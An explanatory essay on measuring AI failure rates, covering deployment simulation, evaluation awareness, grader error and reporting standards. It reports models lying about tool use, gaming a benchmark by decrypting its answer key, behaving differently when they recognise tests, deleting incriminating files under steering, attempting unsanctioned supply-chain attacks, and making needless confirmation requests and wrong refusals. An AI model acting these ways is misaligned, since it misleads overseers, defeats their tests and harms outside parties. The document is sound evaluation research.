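Evaluators who have tested under one distribution, D, can sometimes calculate the failure rate under another, D′. They multiply each query's contribution by a weight that corrects for how often it appeared in the test:

R(D′) = Σ D(x) w(x) p(x), where w(x) = D′(x)/D(x)

If fᵢ is 1 when the i-th of n randomly drawn test queries produces a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

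(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) fᵢ

This is importance sampling again. Angell and colleagues applied it to outputs, and here it applies to queries.

Take a test of 600 routine queries with 3 failures and 400 difficult ones with 40. The failure rate in the test is 4.3%. If 95% of queries in use are routine, each routine query gets a weight of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, and each difficult one gets 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. The estimated failure rate in use is

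(3 × 1.58 + 40 × 0.125) / 1,000 ≈ 0.98%

Large weights make such an estimate sensitive to individual results. If a test of 1,000 queries includes only two of a kind that makes up 10% of use, each has a weight of 50, and a single failure adds five percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

The formula breaks down when users send queries that the test could never have included. Then D(x) is zero and the weight would require division by zero. Let u be the share of use that the test leaves out. The true rate is

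R(D′) = (1 − u) × (rate on covered queries) + u × (rate on the rest)

and the last rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 2% of the queries in the example came with attached files and the test had none, the failure rate in use would lie somewhere between 0.96% and 2.96%. When failures are rare, a much smaller gap is enough to make the estimate useless. If covered queries fail once in 100,000 and the test leaves out 0.1% of use, the true rate could be anything from about 1 to 101 in 100,000.

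The formula also requires p(x) to be the same in the test and in use, so the configuration and the grader's standard must not change. When Anthropic added the Claude.ai system prompt to Claude Opus 4.8, the failure rate on harmful requests fell by more than half. Reweighting the results obtained without the prompt could not have predicted that drop, because the prompt changed p rather than D.

Evaluators of language models must also choose how to define x. If x is the exact text of a query, p(x) is fixed by definition for a given configuration, but few long messages in use will match a test message word for word. If x is a group of messages with the same topic or difficulty, the same groups will appear in the test and in use, but the estimate is right only if the mix of messages within each group is also the same. For example, nurses and worried parents both ask about medicine doses, and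 a model may handle their questions very differently.

For conventional software, one can bound the failure rate without sorting the inputs. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, rescales a worst-case bound on the failure rate according to how often each segment of the code runs under the new profile. In some cases this gives a maximum failure rate that holds for every profile, which is the closest thing to a failure guarantee that belongs to the program alone. A language model's weights don't divide into such segments, and a maximum over all queries is of little use if even one jailbreak works reliably.

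### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Evaluators don't need weights if they can draw their test queries from actual use. An unreleased model has no actual use yet, so OpenAI takes conversations that people had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this *deployment simulation*. It has five steps, where Y is the old model and X is the new one.

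1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. What remains is a *prefix*, which serves as the query.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers haven't yet listed.
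4. The researchers fix a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour they want to track. The share of X's replies that each grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

In this notation, the forecast is R_X(D_Y) and the outcome is R_X(D_X), with a separate rate for each grader. The method therefore assumes that people will write to the new model much as they wrote to the old one. Freezing the graders matters because a stricter standard after release would raise the rate even if X behaved just as it had in the simulation. Real conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

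The researchers simulate only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments they continued for several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates. The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers leave out temporary chats, business accounts, employees, the programming tool Codex, traffic through the developer interface, and conversations with attached files. The check after release leaves out the same conversations, so a good match is not evidence about failures in them.

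### How close the forecasts came

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result. In *calculator hacking*, for example, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched the web.

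The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

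The forecast for lying about tools is the study's best evidence that a change in the failure rate can come from the configuration. The rate of this lying in actual use tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted this using only conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, so most of the rise can't have come from a change in what users asked.

Williams and colleagues first compare how well the simulation and OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that previously led to misbehaviour, predict whether a rate will rise or fall. Across three releases, the rate for a given kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7.

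Three of the challenging prompts' six mistakes concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change at all three releases. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. A fixed test can't register changes once every model passes, which is a real weakness, but the result is narrower than the figures of 92% and 54% suggest. In the 14 cases where rates changed by less, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

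A developer can't use the 92% directly, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. A more useful figure is how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. By the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. Readers can easily miss the condition on the 92%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions it in the body of the article but omits it from the key points at the top.

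OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all the forecasts, but for GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's rates does about as well. Across all three releases and 20 categories, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

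The researchers had registered this comparison as their main hypothesis, and the data did not support it. They scored each forecast rate q against K flagged replies in a sample of N with

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted most heavily against it, and lying about tools most heavily in its favour. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation had the smaller error in 8. That advantage is partly built in, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5 times in those categories.

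If GPT-5.2's rates predict GPT-5.4's about as well as running GPT-5.4 does, much of what the rates measure must be common to both models. The common factor could be the users, the graders or the product, which all stayed broadly the same, or the resemblance between successive models from one developer. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than estimates based on challenging prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers made those prompt-based estimates by fitting a line relating test scores to rates in use, with data from only three earlier models. Williams and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the baseline stronger, and before it the simulation's forecasts had been more accurate in 8 of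 9 categories.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts in March, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and didn't look at the outcomes until the next day. The April forecasts are better evidence than a retrospective analysis, but they don't show how accurate a forecast would have been when OpenAI decided to release the model.

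The largest error was on calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but GPT-5.4 produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. The simulation also forecast that the rate would fall, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

A small error in an estimated failure rate matters less when the rates being compared differ greatly. OpenAI used a simulation of this kind to estimate GPT-5.5's harassment rate in ordinary traffic. Its harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 1.7. Even if the GPT-5.5 estimate was too low by the same factor, the failure rate on OpenAI's difficult conversations was still more than 180 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

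Deployment simulation is also unsuitable for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling prefixes that are likely to cause trouble, then using the reweighting formula to correct for the bias. Oversampling can't help with failures that only a new feature will provoke, because none of the old prefixes involves that feature.

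The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. They calculated that a kind occurring more than once in about 35,000 conversations would very probably have appeared at least ten times, and assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking is a single example and a fairly common one.

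### Changed conversations and an imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. Williams and colleagues separate these errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own users. Write R_sim for a rate in the simulation and R_use for a rate in the product. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

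R_use(D_new) / R_sim(D_old) = [R_use(D_new) / R_sim(D_new)] × [R_sim(D_new) / R_sim(D_old)]

The first ratio on the right compares the product with the simulation on conversations from the same users, so it measures the error in the simulated environment. The second keeps the simulation the same and changes the prefixes, so it measures the effect of a change in D. The two effects can cancel out, so if the simulation halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be right by accident.

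For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate replies and the software in the real product, which they have since corrected.

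The researchers had expected D in the reweighting formula to change, but found that p had changed more. They had tested a slightly different configuration from the one they released. The result compares conversations from one product a few months apart, so it doesn't show that query distributions matter little in general. Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a model with major new abilities, and they describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

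A realistic environment is hardest to build for agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks. One programming task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

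The researchers tried this with about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. They gave a third model a real session and a simulated one, and it had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. This shows only that one particular judge couldn't tell the sessions apart. A forecast needs the simulated sessions to have realistic rates of misbehaviour, and when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the rates were close to those in the real ones.

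Rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues followed the earlier models week by week and found that the rate for a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so changes in users' behaviour don't explain all of the drift. Because GPT-5.2's rate of harassment can change even within one product, a published rate needs dates as well as the model's name. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

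### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations and compared their failure rates with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

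*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the comparison to five models and finds a correlation of 0.65 between the rates on WildChat and in actual use. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The errors were much larger, at a factor of about 37, in six categories related to agents' work, including calculator hacking and lying about tools. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Such a collection leaves out many of the situations in which a model could lie about a tool, and reweighting the conversations cannot add them.

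Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which some graders use to judge whether the model was being dishonest. In the three-model study, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error on the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

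Some failures carried over to these different conversations. GPT-5.1 committed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate it had in ChatGPT, although no user from 2023 had seen the behaviour. This supports attributing the tendency to the configuration, but not to the weights alone, because Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the product's safety systems and describe the results as the behaviour of the deployed system.

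Rankings of models may carry over from one set of conversations to another better than failure rates do. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both sets of results, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. The two sets of conversations are very different, so this is evidence of a general difference in quality between the models. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures rather than the serious ones it is meant to find. They acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models.

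### Who checks the forecasts

OpenAI developed the method, ran the models, chose the categories and graders, and supplied the traffic for both the forecasts and the check. Nobody outside the company can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. The researchers did register their hypotheses publicly, and they reported a failed hypothesis and corrections that made their results look worse. For example, they corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000, after a copying error that had favoured the simulation. An outside auditor with access to the traffic could still check what registration doesn't cover, such as whether the graders flag the right replies.

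OpenAI has since applied the approach to agents. For GPT-5.5, a simulation on employees' Codex sessions forecast more misbehaviour in most categories than GPT-5.4 had shown. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran on the same tasks, so the difference on that distribution is due to the two configurations. However, the tasks came from inside an AI company, and programming work at a hospital or bank could give a different ratio.

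## Models that recognise tests and agents that shape their own inputs

In the formula R(D) = Σ D(x) p(x), the configuration determines p(x) but not the weights D(x), so an evaluator could choose the queries before choosing the model. This separation is harder to maintain in practice. Test queries are often recognisable as tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. A model that works through many steps, or that people use for months, also partly determines which queries it receives.

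### How easily a model can spot a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and six groups of traditional evaluations. They gave each finished run to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether the run came from real use or a test. They also had two monitors read the model's written reasoning. One looked for explicit statements that someone was testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want to see.

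| Source of the runs | Classified as a test when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
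| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

(Scheming is the covert pursuit of a goal that the developers didn't intend, and reward hacking is getting a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task.)

The detector identified tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, which can look much like a benchmark.

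The detector had an easier task than the model that did the work, because it saw the whole run and was asked whether that run was a test. On AIME, the detector classified nearly every run as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in fewer than 2% of them. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while solving a problem, or may consider it without writing it down.

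### Recognition and behaviour

A model may be just as likely to fail when it recognises a test as when it doesn't. For example, it might solve mathematics problems equally well whether or not it classifies them as exam questions.

A model's outputs are also a poor guide to whether it has registered that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activations of six open-weight models on short prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and used the average difference to define a direction in each model's activations. At the best layer, a prompt's position along that direction distinguished benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty benchmark voiced no awareness of being tested.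 The models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts whose activations looked most test-like.

A model can also mention being tested more often for reasons other than greater awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrases them.

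To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to alter the recognition, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did in a 2025 study of anti-scheming training. As Heidari and colleagues recount, counterfactual tests showed that reasoning about being evaluated lowered the rate of covert actions, the hidden misconduct that the training targets. Part of the measured improvement after training may therefore come from models recognising the tests. Models also became more likely to voice awareness of being evaluated during reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming.

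Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted text into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that voiced awareness of being tested had little causal effect on benchmark behaviour. They also cite Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such awareness raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5 on a safety benchmark. These results are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the test.

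### Suppressing awareness from inside

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a more invasive experiment, which used 100 invented scenarios where the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, and it voiced awareness of being tested more than 80% of the time.

Anthropic then chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent ideas such as fake content, fiction or testing. The evaluators pushed the activations against each direction in turn, at every token. This always reduced voiced awareness of being tested. For some directions it also produced misbehaviour, usually in 1 to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8 to 9%. Pushing against ten randomly chosen directions produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the effect was more than general damage to the model.

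The effect varied between sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested every time, and suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent (one to a few cases). In scenarios about financial crime, it voiced awareness only 10% of the time, and suppression produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with no suppression, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios, so recognition seems to explain only part of the newer model's better results.

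Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of its directions combined the idea of a test with that of behaving ethically. In one run, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any of the written reasoning that usually accompanies such acts, and the evaluators suspected the intervention might have impaired its reasoning.

Later models responded differently. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the card's finding that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in other recent models.

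Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which steering a model towards this awareness turned a refusal into compliance. A model may be less likely to refuse a request that it classifies as a harmless exercise. The paper also gives an example of the opposite effect, in which steering a model away from awareness made it carry out a harmful task. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a recognisable test always makes a model look safer than it is.

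### Wrong queries or a hidden rate

These results can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the cue that marks a query as a test is part of the query. A request to tidy up files at an obviously invented company and the same request at a real one are different values of x, each with its own p(x). The formula still holds, and the test correctly measured the failure rate on queries that seldom occur in use. On the second reading, the model's true failure rate is the rate at which it would fail if it did not recognise the queries as tests, and the test does not measure that rate.

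Suppose a model never fails on queries it takes for tests, fails on 4% of the others, and takes queries for tests as often as the GPT-5.2 detector did. On OpenAI-Proof QA, where the detector missed the most tests, the model would fail about 0.04% of the time. In real conversations it would fail 0.9462 × 4%, or 3.78% of the time, and in simulated ones 3.80%. The 3.78% rate determines how many failures users would see, though a supporter of the hidden rate would call 4% the true figure. The rate users see is lower because the model would mistake about one real conversation in 20 for a test.

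The first reading predicts that evaluators will get the right rate if their queries contain the same cues as real ones, in the same proportions, however the model interprets them. It also predicts that real conversations resembling tests will have test-like failure rates. The second reading predicts that removing the model's awareness of being tested will reveal the same rate however the evaluators remove it. The Sonnet 4.5 results count against this, since suppressing different directions gave rates from 0 to 9% on the same scenarios. A defender of the second reading could reply that some directions removed awareness less completely than others.

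Suppression has another drawback as a way of uncovering a hidden rate. Pushing on a model's activations changes the configuration, so the 8 to 9% is the altered model's rate on test queries, which may differ from the original model's rate on real queries. Anthropic recognised a version of this problem with Opus 4.6. Considering whether a request is a test might be part of how that model spots misuse. If so, it would do the same with real misuse, and suppression would make the model look more dangerous than it is in use. thezvi thinks this shouldn't be hard to check. One way would be to see whether the same internal representations are active when real users attempt misuse.

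The second reading is still useful as a hypothesis about the failure profile. If a model misbehaves whenever it finds no sign of a test, an evaluator can expect more failures in any new setting without such signs. The formula alone does not support this prediction, because p(x) could take any value on untested queries.

Under either reading, evaluators cannot repair an unrealistic test by calculation. Of about 10,000 GPT-5.2 runs in the scheming tests, the detector classified all but about one as tests, so reweighting the results towards queries that don't look like tests would mean relying on that single run. Evaluators also cannot just discard the runs in which the model voices awareness. Anthropic notes that this works only if the model voices awareness whenever it has it. Discarding those runs would leave none from the sabotage scenarios. It also changes D, because the remaining queries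 are those least like tests and may offer less temptation.

### Agents that reach different situations

A model that recognises a test can act in ways that change its later input. Heidari and colleagues mention an analysis of Opus 4.6 on 1,266 problems from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. In two cases, after ordinary searching had failed, the model inferred that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one and decrypted the answer key. Its later input then contained an answer that the evaluators had tried to keep from it. The model tried this in 16 other cases without success.

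Any agent affects its own input to some extent, usually in more ordinary ways. An agent's tenth query, for example, includes the results of its first nine actions, so two agents that start the same task can soon face different queries.

Suppose agents A and B receive the same programming tasks. In some runs, the agent tries to change a protected file and gets a permission error. A run counts as a failure if the agent does something unauthorised, such as working around the protection.

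| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach a permission error | 10% | 50% |
| Failures among those runs | 20% | 10% |
| Failures among the other runs | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failures among all runs | 2.9% | 5.25% |

Agent B is half as likely as Agent A to fail in either situation, but it fails nearly twice as often overall because it runs into the error five times as often. This could not happen if both agents faced the same distribution of queries. Each agent has produced its own distribution.

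An evaluator could write transcripts that stop at the permission error and let each agent continue. B would then look safer, with a failure rate of 10% against 20%. If the evaluator instead put B into the situations that A had reached, in the same proportions, B would fail in

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.45%

of cases, little more than a quarter of its actual rate.

Deployment simulation partly avoids this error because the new model carries out its whole turn, but any earlier turns in the conversation come from the old model. Williams and colleagues also note that recorded tool results are less helpful when the new model takes a substantially different path. They took care to reproduce failures such as lost connections, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. How often an agent encounters such failures can therefore matter as much as how it reacts to them.

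A well-defined rate returns if the evaluators fix the distribution of starting tasks, D₀, and count whole runs. Let z be a starting task, and sort the runs by the situation s that they reach, so that each run belongs to one situation. If v(s | z) is the chance that a run from z reaches s, and p(s) is the chance of failure there, the chance that a run from z fails is

q(z) = Σ v(s | z) p(s), added up over the situations

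and the failure rate is

R(D₀) = Σ D₀(z) q(z), added up over the starting tasks

This is the original formula with a starting task in place of the query and a whole run in place of the output. The agent influences v but not D₀. The environment also influences v, so both agents need the same files and permissions, and tools that respond in the same way.

However, R(D₀) no longer gives a rate for each situation. B's 5.25% could come from many combinations of how often it meets permission errors and how often it fails after one, and the developer's best remedy depends on the combination. Training B to check permissions first, so that it meets the error as rarely as A does, would lower its rate to 1.45% without changing either p(s). Halving its failure rate after an error would lower its overall rate only to 2.75%.

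### Users who adapt

Holding the starting tasks fixed is harder when users choose them with the model in mind. Suppose that a chatbot wrongly refuses half of all harmless questions about medicine doses and 1% of other harmless questions. If dose questions make up 10% of the total, it wrongly refuses 5.9% of all these questions. Many users then stop asking about doses, and the share of dose questions falls to 2%. The failure rate drops to just under 2%, although the model is the same and those users are no better served. Users' changes in behaviour can also raise the rate, as when someone publishes a jailbreak and others copy it.

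OpenAI expects every release to change the mix of inputs, especially when users adapt to new abilities. Changes in the conversations were not the main cause of the largest errors in its GPT-5.4 forecasts. But the simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would have responded to what the new model wrote.

An evaluator can account for users adapting to a model by fixing the population of users instead of their messages. A company could assign users at random to two models and count the failures in each group. The groups would start out alike on average, so any later difference in what they ask would be an effect of the models. This gives each model a definite failure rate for that population over that period, but the rate leaves out questions that people have learnt not to ask. To detect those, the company would also have to compare what the two groups ask about.

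## How to report a failure rate

Even when a failure rate was measured on a definite group of users, a reader who sees only "2.4%" can't tell which users or dates it covers. A report therefore has to state the following.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The configuration and the dates of the test | A new system prompt, filter or update can change the rate while the model keeps its name. |
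| Where the queries came from and how evaluators selected them | Queries chosen because earlier models failed on them usually give a higher rate than a random sample of use. |
| What counts as a failure | The same outputs can give very different results under different standards, as METR found when it scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. |
| The grader, and how often it errs in each direction | When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. |
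| The number of queries and of outputs per query | A thousand outputs may come from 1,000 queries or from ten, and ten queries are weak evidence about any others. |
| The failure rate for each type of query | Readers whose users send a different mix can calculate their own rate. |
| What the interval covers | An interval for the test's own queries can be much narrower than one for all queries of that kind, and neither covers queries of another kind. |

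The configuration to report includes the limit on how long a model may work, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising such limits changes measured capability. AISI has also released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they look precise or stable. Evaluators who use such a tool should report the stopping rule as well as the number of outputs, because the usual interval formulas assume that the results did not determine when the test ended.

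### When a test finds no failures

Suppose that evaluators draw 1,000 queries independently from D, collect one output for each, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is R, the chance of this result is (1 − R)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance equals 5% when

R = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would pass the whole test less than 5% of the time. For n queries without a failure, the bound is about 3/n. Evaluators who want to show that a rate is below one in 100,000 therefore need about 300,000 queries without a failure.

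The bound applies only to D. If the test left out some kind of query, the configuration could fail on that kind every time. The bound also requires 1,000 separate queries. If the evaluators had drawn ten queries and run each 100 times, a configuration that always fails on a fifth of the queries in D would have an 11% chance of showing no failures. After such a test with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of queries that always fail would be 26%.

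AISI published a result of this kind in December 2026, after testing whether models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's other run. If a failure means not breaking in, the 12 successes give a 95% upper confidence bound of 22% on GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of failing against this network.

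AISI's results put almost no bound on the failure rate for networks in general, because AISI tested only one network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways that network differed from most real ones. It had no security team responding to the attack and no cloud services, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

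### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Let s be the share of failures that the grader catches and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

M = sR + f(1 − R)

If the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.5% of good outputs, then

M = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999 ≈ 0.59%

If a model fails on 100 of 100,000 outputs, and the grader flags 90 of those failures and about 500 good outputs, the measured failure rate is about 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1%. About 85% of the grader's flags would be wrong. Grader errors can also make differences between models look smaller. With the same grader, a second model with twice the true failure rate would have a measured rate of 0.68%, only about 15% higher than the first model's.

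Solving the formula for R gives the correction:

R = (M − f) / (s − f) = (0.005895 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.1%

This works only if the evaluators know f very accurately. If they believed f was 0.4%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.21%, and if they believed it was 0.6%, they would get a rate slightly below zero. To measure f to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 76,000 good outputs.

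Having people check the roughly 590 flagged outputs takes much less work. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm 90 failures, or 0.09% of all outputs, and dividing by s, the share of failures the grader catches, gives 0.1% again. An error in s distorts the estimate less. If the evaluators put s at 80% instead of 90%, they would calculate a rate of 0.11%. They still need to estimate s for the model they are testing, because a grader may miss a larger share of one model's failures than another's.

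AISI explains in a post on cheating that its staff read transcripts from capability tests for a similar reason, to make sure that cheating has not inflated the published scores.

### A published claim, rewritten in full

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes another AISI test. GPT-6 Astra reportedly completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. The article mentions that the test was a simulation and that AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity, but readers need more information than that to interpret the 29.2% figure.

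The test was prompted by real incidents. In July 2026, AISI ran security challenges with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how some of the models acted against people and organisations unconnected to the tests. AISI then had a language model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to provoke such behaviour. In each scenario, the tested model had a difficult challenge and a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

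*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own report, has the details needed to rewrite the claim as follows.

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release in September 2026, AISI tested it at maximum reasoning effort, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. A language model wrote the test scenarios to provoke attacks on outsiders during difficult security challenges. Other language models simulated the tools, websites and people. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra at least tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the permitted targets, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Language models graded the runs, and researchers validated the grading by human review. Some runs reached their limit before the model could attempt the delivery, and the models may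 have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

This version replaces "completed" with "at least tried to deliver" because the 29.2% appears to include blocked attempts. Souly and colleagues describe the final stage as one in which the simulated maintainer either accepted the code or blocked it. Many runs ended earlier, when the model was trying to create a fake account. AISI treats creating a fake identity as outside the permitted scope, so a broader definition of failure that included these runs would give a higher rate.

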